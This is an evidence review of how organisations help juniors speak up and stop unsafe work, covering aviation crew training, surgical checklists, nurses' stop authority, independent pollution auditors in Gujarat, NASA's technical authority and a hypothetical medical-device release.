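
Suppose a captain is flying an approach through cloud, with a ridge ahead, and lets the aircraft sink below the proper path. The first officer might begin with a hint and then follow the script:

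| Step | What the first officer says or does | What the captain learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "It's pretty murky down there." | Very little |
| Probe | "Are you happy with our height?" | Which instrument to look at |
| Alert | "Captain, we're 300 feet below the glide path, and there's high ground ahead." | The facts and the danger |
| Challenge | "Captain, we're too low. Go around now." | Exactly what to do |
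| Emergency | "I have control." The first officer adds power, climbs away and tells the controller. | The first officer is no longer asking |

The captain can end the sequence at any point by correcting the height or giving a good reason not to. Under the two-challenge rule, the first officer takes over if the captain does not respond adequately to two clear challenges, which in this example are the alert and the challenge. The hint and the probe don't count because a busy captain could easily miss their point.

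The rule dates from a time when airlines worried about pilots who fell ill at the controls without anyone noticing. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper and colleagues, captains pretended to become incapacitated during final approach. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take control.

The rule is harder to apply to a captain who is awake and says "no", as the captain at Lubbock did. If an airline's rule covers only captains who fail to respond, a firm refusal counts as a response, and the first officer has no clear right to take over. The airline therefore has to specify which answers are inadequate, most simply by naming conditions, such as a stall warning near the ground, in which the only adequate answer is to go around.

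Hospitals have borrowed the rule, but a nurse can't take over an operation from a surgeon. TeamSTEPPS, a training programme from the US health and defence departments, therefore tells staff to voice a concern at least twice and then go to a supervisor or further up the chain of command. It also teaches three increasingly strong phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue".

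A script should make speaking up less socially risky, because the organisation chose the words and a colleague who uses them is following procedure. It should also make the speaker more likely to be heard if the listener has learned that these words signal a serious warning. But it offers little help to someone who isn't sure anything is wrong.

### Attitudes, behaviour and accidents

O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, combined 20 studies of this training in acute hospital care. It improved observed behaviour by 1.25 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person above about 89 per cent of untrained people. Knowledge improved by 1.05 standard deviations, but attitudes by only 0.22. The studies did not provide enough evidence to tell whether patients fared better or whether the benefits lasted.

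Behaviour changed more than attitudes, probably in part because many people already approve of teamwork before the course, so their attitudes have little room to improve. Observers may also rate people soon after the course on the skills they have just practised, so a high score is weak evidence of how they would act under pressure a year later.

Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent in 74 American veterans' hospitals that had introduced surgical team training based on crew resource management, compared with 7 per cent in 34 that had not yet done so. But the trained hospitals began with 17 deaths per 1,000 procedures and the others with 15, and both groups ended with 14. The trained hospitals may have improved more partly because they had more room to improve. Their teams had also begun holding briefings guided by checklists, so classroom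 training was not the only change.

The US Navy's experience is less encouraging. In *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) found that naval aviators considered the training useful, knew its content and approved of assertiveness, even towards senior officers. But they also believed that they themselves performed as well in an emergency as in normal flight, while recognising that others did not.

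The researchers then examined 238 serious accidents involving fighters, other tactical aircraft and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. Neither the overall accident rate nor the rate of accidents involving a CRM failure changed significantly over the period. CRM failures occurred in 69 per cent of the accidents, compared with 56 per cent in an earlier study covering 1990 to 1996. That share could rise without teamwork getting worse, for example if mechanical failures became rarer.

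The Navy study can't rule out that CRM prevented accidents. Every naval aviator had to take the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The Navy had introduced it in the late 1980s, and if it had prevented a steady number of accidents each year from then on, the rate from 1997 to 2007 would still have looked flat. Wars and new aircraft also changed the kind of flying crews did. The study does show that approval of CRM is a poor guide to its effect on safety, because nearly everyone approved and the accident rate did not detectably fall.

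The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a coalition of American government and industry bodies, looked for CRM failures in 18 airline accidents and incidents in which crews lost control of the aircraft. *SE199* reports that in many of them CRM was not effective when crews needed it most. Often the monitoring pilot could not convey how serious the situation was in a way that changed what the flying pilot did. This sample of accidents and incidents leaves out the flights on which CRM worked. CAST's *Enhanced Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training* (2022) asked the FAA to revise its guidance as necessary to emphasise the monitoring pilot's duties.

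### Trials of speaking-up training

Daniel Raemer and colleagues ran one of the more rigorous tests, reported in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They studied 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions who were taking a compulsory crisis management course. All took part in a simulated operation with three events that called for speaking up, one involving a surgeon, one a nurse and one a fellow anaesthetist. The researchers randomly assigned 35 to attend a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation and 36 afterwards.

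The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three events. A trial this small would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in the share who spoke up from 50 to about 80 per cent, so a modest benefit remains possible. But a hospital has little reason to expect a dramatic change from sending its senior staff to a single workshop.

Afterwards, the anaesthetists discussed what had held them back. The most common reasons included uncertainty about the issue, respect for experience and the repercussions they expected. A set formula for speaking up was among the things they most often called helpful, even though the workshop had not measurably changed what they did. Trainees may be easier to influence. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues, also in Boston, reported that anaesthesia trainees made better use of the two-challenge rule after learning it in a debriefing.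 However, the researchers compared trainees with their own earlier performance, and people may do better in a second simulation simply because they know what to expect.

Jan Schmutz, Bastian Grande and Hugo Sax reported a more positive result with hand hygiene in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting of the Society in Europe* (2022). Two-person anaesthesia teams twice prepared a simulated patient for surgery while a doctor working for the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Nobody spoke up the first time. Between rounds, 12 teams received information about hygiene. Another eight received the same information, thought about what stops them from speaking up, and learned a simple formula for doing so. In the second round, these eight teams spoke up 13 per cent more.

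The result is promising, but it comes from very few teams, and the abstract reports neither random assignment nor a significance test. Participants rated their ability to speak up at 5.5 out of 7 from the start, yet at first nobody spoke up in the exercise. The change in this rating did not differ between the groups. A hospital that evaluates its training by asking staff how confident they feel could therefore easily misjudge whether it works.

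Longer programmes may work better. *The Impact of a 22-Month Multistep Implementation Program on Speaking-Up Behavior* (2022) describes an anaesthesia department that combined several methods over nearly two years. At the end, its staff reported more speaking up than a benchmark. But these were again people's perceptions, and the study compared them with a benchmark rather than a randomly chosen group.

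Reviews of the wider research are similarly cautious. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* (Guraya, Ennab and colleagues, 2026) reports that several systematic reviews of health care interventions found modest, uneven gains that were hard to sustain. According to *A 360‐Degree View of Unprofessional Behaviours Between Nurses*, which draws on a 2022 review of 14 earlier reviews, nobody yet knows how effective speaking up is. A programme could therefore lead staff to raise more warnings without making patients any safer.

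### Checklists performed and checklists ticked

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient and the operation, and mention anything that worries them. The checklist helps people notice a forgotten antibiotic and gives a junior nurse a scheduled turn to speak, so the nurse doesn't have to interrupt a surgeon.

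In a 2009 paper, Alex Haynes and colleagues compared nearly 4,000 surgical patients from before the checklist was introduced with nearly 4,000 from after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. In a 2014 paper, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Adjusted mortality was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that chance could explain. Complications changed little, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

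The Ontario data are consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in Haynes's hospitals. Neither study had a control group. Haynes's hospitals had chosen to take part, knew that observers were collecting data and had local leaders who introduced the checklist, so other improvements may have contributed to the gain. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and the hospitals reported using it almost every time.

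A trial in two Norwegian hospitals provides some support for the checklist itself. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it to surgical specialties in random order, which helps separate its effect from general improvement. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell overall from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

The American surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that the checklist had failed in Ontario because teams had not really used it. Urbach's data cannot confirm this because they include no observations from the operating theatres. But in a 2012 study, Shauna Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100 per cent compliance with the checks before the first cut. No team completed all 13 checks, and the average was 4.

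A nurse may have to submit a completed checklist when the surgeon is keen to start and nobody else has stopped to listen. Ticking the boxes takes a few seconds and annoys no one. Leaving them blank creates a record of the team's failure, and insisting on a proper pause means confronting the surgeon, which the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary. If managers then reward high completion rates, they encourage the ticking but not necessarily the conversation, and this can lead to decoupling, where the records are near-perfect but the team may have skipped the check.

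### Nurses who could stop a procedure

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, and it can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a project in more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to make doctors follow five precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. Nurses watched the insertion with a checklist and could halt the procedure if a doctor missed a step, unless it was an emergency. This is a stop authority, a formal power to halt an activity without the agreement of the person who wants to continue.

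The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. But the units also received carts with all the necessary equipment, and each had a doctor and a nurse leading the project. Staff discussed every day whether to remove each line, and teams regularly saw their own infection rates. The units were also working on a wider safety programme. Because these changes happened together and there was no control group, Pronovost's team could not tell how much the nurses' power contributed.

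Sean Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2004 on an earlier project at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, where nurses needed to intervene in about a third of catheter insertions in the first month of using a checklist. Over nearly five years, the infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter days to zero in the project's unit and from 5.7 to 1.6 in a comparison unit. Infections therefore became rarer even without the full programme, though it may well have reduced them further.

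English hospitals later tried to repeat Michigan's success. Their infection rates also fell sharply, but Julian Bion and colleagues concluded in 2013 that this was probably part of a wider improvement already under way. A nurse's power to stop a doctor may still have helped in Michigan. It was more credible there because hospital leaders had agreed to support it and the five precautions left little room for argument. A nurse can point out an unwashed hand without disputing a doctor's clinical judgement.

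### Psychological safety and leaders who listen

The organisational scholar Amy Edmondson defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that members of psychologically safe teams did more to learn from one another and from their errors. Such teams may also report more mistakes because they hide fewer, so a manager who treats every rise in reported errors as a failure could punish the team whose members feel safest speaking up.

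In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson reported a survey of 23 intensive care units for newborns. People in higher-status jobs generally felt safer speaking up, but the gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated others' contributions. This fits the experiment in which students spoke up far more often to a surgeon who had told them their opinions mattered. The survey can't establish cause, because leaders may find it easier to be welcoming in a team that already gets on well.

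Psychological safety seems hard to produce with a course. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* describes a Swiss trial in which Stutz and colleagues randomly assigned operating theatre staff to simulation training or a video. Neither significantly improved psychological safety or knowledge of hygiene. Participants liked the simulation much more and said they were more willing to speak up after it, but the trial did not measure whether they spoke up more.

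Feeling safe isn't always enough either. Guraya and colleagues point out that people who feel safe may still keep quiet because speaking seems pointless or inappropriate, while others speak despite the risk because they feel responsible. Several of the 17 health workers they interviewed in Dubai gave loyalty or conscience as their reason for speaking up, without relying on feeling safe or being skilled at communication.

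Most speaking-up training is for juniors. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises this approach for putting the burden on the people with most to lose and ignoring leaders' part in keeping them quiet. In the study, obstetricians joined simulated emergencies and deliberately made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally at five points. Their colleagues didn't know this was planned. The researchers later interviewed 12 of the obstetricians about what leaders do to encourage or discourage challenges. Watching colleagues struggle to object to an obvious mistake may teach senior doctors something that a lecture on approachability would not.

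Most of the airline pilots surveyed for *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) thought captains set the tone on the flight deck. Most had also, as first officers, hesitated to share safety information or felt silenced after doing so. Perkins and colleagues argue that crew resource management (CRM) doesn't adequately equip captains to make a flight deck psychologically safe. The FAA's guidance does cover listening and leadership, so the problem may lie more in what captains practise than in what CRM is meant to teach.

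The best evidence for training leaders is Zohar and Polachek's factory experiment, in which giving supervisors feedback on what they said to workers in everyday conversations improved safety audit scores. The experiment did not test how supervisors responded to a warning.

### When the listener refuses

Better listening doesn't help if the person in charge hears the concern and rejects it. At a 691-bed hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist prescribed the drug dofetilide to a patient whose heart tracing showed it was unsafe. Nurses and pharmacists emphatically warned the cardiologist of the danger, but the cardiologist insisted on giving the drug. The patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. More assertiveness training would probably not have helped, because the staff had already spoken plainly.

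Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025) report in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* that the hospital concluded from its review that nurses had no clear way to take a concern further while there was still time. The hospital therefore drew up a list of people they could call immediately, up to its chief medical officer. Department heads endorsed the list, and every nursing unit received training. Nursing supervisors carried copies with telephone numbers, but the copies displayed at nursing stations did not include the numbers.

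About a year later, the researchers began surveying nursing staff. Of the 128 whose answers they analysed, 89 had at some time worried that a doctor or other provider might harm a patient. More than half of those 89 had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact beyond that person and their own supervisor. About a quarter of all respondents said they had used the new pathway, and 79 per cent said they would use it in future. But 47 per cent were unsure how to use it, and only 46 per cent said it had made them more confident about reporting concerns.

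Only about 9 per cent of the staff who received the survey responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. Sur and colleagues also did not record how often staff used the pathway or whether a call prevented a dangerous treatment. The pathway addresses the problem that the dofetilide case exposed, since it gives a nurse someone else to persuade, but that person still has to answer the phone and be willing to overrule a colleague. One respondent worried about what happens once someone receives the information, and another feared retaliation.

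### Which link each method changes

| Method | Main link it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CRM with regular practice | Noticing, speaking and listening | The captain may still refuse to change course |
| Escalating script | Speaking, and acting if it ends in a takeover | The junior may not be sure there is a danger |
| Single workshop | Speaking, if it has any effect | Colleagues and leaders behave as before |
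| Surgical checklist | Noticing and speaking | The team may tick the boxes without pausing |
| Nurse's power to stop | Acting | The nurse may be afraid to use it |
| Psychological safety and leader training | Speaking and listening | A leader may listen and make the wrong decision |
| Escalation pathway | Listening, by adding another listener | The next person may not answer or may side with the doctor |

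Improving only one step has a limited effect. Suppose noticing a problem, speaking up, listening and acting each succeed 80 per cent of the time, provided that the previous step has succeeded. The whole sequence then works in 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of cases. A course that got people to speak up every time they noticed a problem would raise that only to 0.8³, or 51 per cent. Improving all four steps to 90 per cent would raise it to 66 per cent.

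## How can oversight be designed to depend less on individual courage?

Organisations can make oversight depend less on courage by requiring named people to approve a project before it can continue, and by choosing and paying those people independently of the project. The best evidence comes from an Indian experiment in which pollution auditors reported much more truthfully once the factories they audited no longer hired or paid them. Most other designs are supported only by a plausible mechanism and a few cases. Adding another checker, the most obvious remedy, may help less than expected.

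### What a second checker adds

Suppose a checker misses 10 per cent of faults. If a second checker is equally good and works independently, a fault gets past both of them only 1 per cent of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose the second checker accepts the first one's verdict half the time and checks properly the other half. The first still misses 10 per cent of faults. The second misses all of those when accepting the verdict, and a tenth of them when checking properly:

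0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

The pair now misses 5.5 per cent of faults, so the second checker is only half as useful. The effect is similar if the second checker never copies the first but has the same blind spots, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading summary.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse's information or behaviour had influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's units, describes the second check as "performative at best". One nurse saw no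 point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". However, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* attributes a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking, though it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one.

People may also take less care when they know that someone else will check. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because of this "social shirking". If two independent checkers each become careless enough to miss 32 per cent of faults, together they miss about 10 per cent (0.32²), which is no better than one careful checker who misses 10 per cent.

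Sagan also warned that a single event can disable both a component and its backup, and that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. He saw the Challenger launch, in which the cold stiffened both O-rings, as an example. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he argues that Thiokol's managers dropped their objection after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

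Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had data on how strong the neglect was. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are the most effective force, at 84 per cent, and six are useless. If each extra guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, five guards together are about 92 per cent effective. Having more colleagues can also give guards courage. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected them to be much more likely to stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win.

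### Writing first, and letting juniors speak first

One way to keep checkers independent is to have each record a judgement before any discussion. In the line-judging experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, some volunteers wrote down their own answers before they heard anyone else's. They copied far fewer of the group's errors, even when they expected to throw the paper away. At work, a doubter can also point to the written judgement later, instead of having to raise the objection for the first time in front of a superior.

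This method fails if reviewers can see one another's entries, or if they all depend on a briefing from the person who wants approval. Someone who has written down a mistaken view may also defend it more stubbornly.

Another method is to have juniors speak before seniors. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal text from about 200 CE, already has judges in capital cases give their opinions starting with the least senior. A junior who speaks first doesn't have to contradict anyone, and the senior hears an opinion that is not copied from their own.

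Speaking in order still preserves less information than writing separately. Suppose a senior engineer is right nine times in ten, and four juniors are each right two times in three. The senior thinks a design is safe, while all four juniors privately think it unsafe. If all five write down their views, the juniors' combined evidence that the design is unsafe is 2⁴, or 16 to 1, which outweighs the senior's 9 to 1 that it is safe. If the juniors speak in turn, a cascade starts after the first two agree, so the third and fourth answers add nothing. The juniors' evidence is then worth only 4 to 1, and the senior should approve the design.

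When the most senior person speaks first, juniors have good reason to agree at once. In many meetings they defer even when they speak first, because everyone already knows what the boss wants. A chair who has spent a month promoting a product, for example, can't hide that preference by speaking last.

### Making "no" the default

An organisation can decide in advance what will make it stop. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to persuade traders that the market was in trouble. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people write such a rule when they are calm, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

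A limit can be badly chosen. China introduced a similar rule for its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the markets early on two days. Investors may have rushed to sell before the next halt. A limit also needs someone or something to enforce it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon the landing if an approach is unstable, but research by the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews land from about 97 per cent of unstable approaches. NASA's rule against flying with unresolved O-ring damage did not ground the shuttle, because the manager in charge of the boosters kept waiving it. An organisation that sets a limit should therefore also decide who can waive it, and that person should not be the one who wants to proceed.

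When no single measurement can settle a decision, an organisation can require agreement from everyone responsible for a part of the system. Before a rocket launch, the launch director asks each station in turn for a "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the launch. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "Nobody has to win the argument." The person who objects only has to say "no-go" when everyone expects an answer. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, a manager asked whether anyone had comments, heard none and went ahead.

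Giving every station a veto will block some safe launches. If ten stations each independently say "no" without good reason on 2 per cent of safe launches, the chance that at least one of them blocks a given safe launch is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. Managers who lose that many safe launches will be tempted to remove stations from the poll or to punish anyone who says "no". A poll also leaves out people without a station. At Thiokol, the managers spoke for the company, so a go/no-go poll of organisations would have recorded a "go" from Thiokol even though its engineers still objected.

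### Toyota's cord

People will rarely use their authority to stop work if doing so always causes a crisis. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving while they try to fix the problem, and stops only if they have not fixed it by the time the car reaches the end of that worker's section.

A worker who pulls the cord is first asking for help, which takes less nerve than stopping a factory. A false alarm uses a minute of the team leader's time, so the worker can pull the cord even when unsure. Rosenbacke and colleagues add the condition that nobody may punish a worker for pulling it.

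The Fremont plant in California provides some evidence that a factory can change how workers use the power to stop the line. General Motors closed the plant, which had a terrible record for absenteeism and quality, in 1982. It reopened two years later as a joint venture run on Toyota's system and staffed mostly by former employees. By the end of 1986, it was among GM's best plants for quality and productivity. Since most of the workers were the same, their character can hardly explain the change. But the new managers also selected and trained staff carefully and promised to avoid layoffs, so the cord that workers pulled to stop the line may have contributed only a small part of the improvement.

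The cord achieves little where workers don't trust their managers. In 2007, The Wall Street Journal reported that workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled it about 2,000 times a week, while those at a Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs about twice.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Overseers at Boeing and in private factory audits depended financially on the organisations they checked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of removing that dependence.

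The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reporting, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

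The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly chose about half of these plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of readings.
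4. In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
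| Independent readings for the same pollutant that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors put most plants in this range, apparently because it made a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean. But 59 per cent of the independent particle readings were above the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the remaining gap between 39 and 14 per cent suggests some auditors were still inventing numbers.

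Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference. The same firm evidently could report honestly at one factory and understate pollution at another, depending on who was paying and who might check.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water, but the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, where an honest report was most likely to lead to a severe penalty. When the regulator found pollution more than ten times above the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time. For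 plants less than 50 per cent over, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the new system as a package, so they cannot say how much random assignment, central payment or re-checks contributed. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor with guaranteed pay could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings. If factories did the hiring, an auditor facing re-checks might still be lenient to win the next contract. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when this pay began in the second year. But the researchers did not introduce it at random, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

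The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people re-checking them. It is also better evidence about the influence of money than of rank, since a Gujarat auditor who reported a reading just under the limit was probably trying to please a client, not deferring to a superior. Still, the same reform would help someone who wants to report honestly but fears the client's reaction, because the client could no longer dismiss them.

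Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone may not achieve much. Rotation should reduce the effects of familiarity, such as returning factory auditors reporting fewer breaches, but a new auditor who needs the client's money has much the same motive as the old one. Rotation also loses knowledge of the client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's accounts. An organisation could assign inspectors for a fixed term of several years and have somebody else choose the successor.

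### NASA's technical authority

After the Columbia accident, NASA tried to separate technical decisions from schedule and cost. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, says the board expected to find safety staff deeply involved at every level of shuttle management but did not. The board recommended an independent technical authority. Spaceflight Now reported that only this authority would be able to waive technical standards, and that it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

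These powers corresponded to what went wrong in both shuttle accidents. Managers had waived their own limit on the O-rings before the Challenger accident, and they had come to treat foam loss as routine before the Columbia accident.

On 1 August 2004, NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell to the post. A task group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. NASA later replaced the single authority with several, covering engineering, safety and health. Their officials report to headquarters separately from programme managers, so an engineer who loses an argument with a programme manager can appeal through a different chain of command.

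The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam might break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle launched on 4 July and landed safely.

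A safe landing does not prove Griffin right, just as the early shuttle flights did not prove the O-rings safe. But unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, he knew about the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it. The two officials who objected did so without damaging their careers, and one later ran NASA for several months, but they did not stop the launch. A body with the sole right to grant waivers, as the board had proposed, might have been able to stop it.

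The shuttle's later record is also too short to judge the reform by. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost two crews in the first 113 missions, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67 per cent.

The more recent case of Boeing's Starliner is less reassuring. In June 2024, several of the spacecraft's thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station, and NASA spent the summer deciding whether they should return in it. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the agency's 312-page report, whose section on the organisation drew on 66 interviews. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, some staff felt that they had to prove the craft unsafe, instead of Boeing having to prove it safe. One said that opposing the programme's position was like "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About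 Starliner Failure* (2026) highlights technical authorities who felt undervalued or ignored until NASA's formal governance process intervened.

NASA chose the safer option, bringing Starliner back empty and the astronauts home in another spacecraft. On the way down, a thruster in Starliner's crew capsule failed, leaving only one other to control movement in the same direction. If that one had failed too, anyone on board would have died. So the independent authorities may well have helped in the end, but people still had to fight. A member of NASA's safety panel thought that formally declaring a mishap soon after Starliner docked could have made it much clearer who would decide.

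### Confidential reports and written replies

Some people will report a problem only if their boss won't find out who reported it. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, funded by the FAA. Pilots, controllers and others describe an error or hazard, and analysts may telephone them for details before removing their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days.

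The crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974 helped bring about the system. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA.

NASA receives the reports but cannot punish anyone, so people have less reason to fear reporting to it than to a regulator. Small companies find it harder to separate receiving reports from punishing people, and if only three people knew about a fault, removing the reporter's name does little to hide who reported it. Confidential reporting can also reveal that crews keep misreading a chart, but it is too slow to stop a launch the next morning.

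It is easy to acknowledge an open objection and then forget it. An organisation can make this harder by requiring whoever rejects an objection to give written reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the record of a decision should show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge, and name anyone who overrode a warning. Only an independent supervisor would be given the challenger's name. The manager would have to explain the decision to proceed, and a junior colleague could object without publicly opposing the manager.

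The US State Department has had a similar procedure, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. Diplomats can send an objection directly to senior officials in Washington, who must normally give a substantive answer within 30 to 60 working days. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. The government fell about a month later. The procedure can ensure that senior officials read an objection, but not that they agree or act in time.

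The reply becomes a formality if a manager writes it after the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against judging a recorded decision only by its outcome, because people would then avoid necessary risks. A surgeon, for example, could keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

### Rehearsing a stop and counting stops

A person who has never used their authority to stop work may not know whom to call, what to say or whether anyone will obey. Many of the hospital staff with an escalation pathway had this problem. Rehearsals reveal these gaps before they can cause harm. They also let senior people practise being stopped, so that they take less offence when it happens for real.

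The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that shuttle managers practise responding to emergencies that "contain numerous uncertainties and unknowns". A team that rehearses only obvious disasters will not learn how to respond when the danger is uncertain, as it was when foam struck Columbia. Exercises can also measure performance. American nuclear plants stage mock attacks, and Bunn reports that these have revealed weaknesses which the plants then corrected. But the guards know when a test is happening, so the tests are a poor measure of how alert they are on an ordinary night. A company can measure ordinary alertness better by planting a known fault without telling the reviewers, provided that someone can remove it before it does harm.

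Planted faults also help estimate what share of dangerous releases reviewers catch, which the number of stopped releases doesn't show. Suppose two companies each review 100 releases and stop four dangerous ones. The first had five dangerous releases, so its reviewers caught 80 per cent of them, while the second had 20, so its reviewers caught only 20 per cent. If each company had also planted ten dangerous faults, reviewers would probably have caught about eight at the first and about two at the second.

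If reviewers never stop a product, they may be afraid to, or engineers may be fixing every problem before the final review. A rise in stops may mean that products are getting worse or that staff are getting bolder. If managers set a target for stops, reviewers can meet it by blocking trivial things. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. That count also depends on how many decisions needed changing.

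### One release, from test to signature

Imagine a company that makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. It plans to release new software on Friday, and a large hospital group is waiting for it. On Monday a junior tester runs 2,000 simulated treatments. In three of them, the pump gives a double dose after a power cut. The product director thinks this is too rare to justify a delay.

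Months earlier, the company had adopted a rule that any unexplained overdose in testing blocks a release. Only a safety committee can grant an exception. The board appoints the committee's members and sets their pay, and the product director has no say in either. Four reviewers must send the committee their written judgements before they meet, and then state them aloud, starting with the most junior.

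| Step | Who has to act | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Record the overdoses | The tester | An outside laboratory, which re-examines a random fifth of the runs, may find them |
| Unlock the software | The release engineer | The release waits |
| Judge the danger | Each of the four reviewers | A missing judgement counts as "no" |
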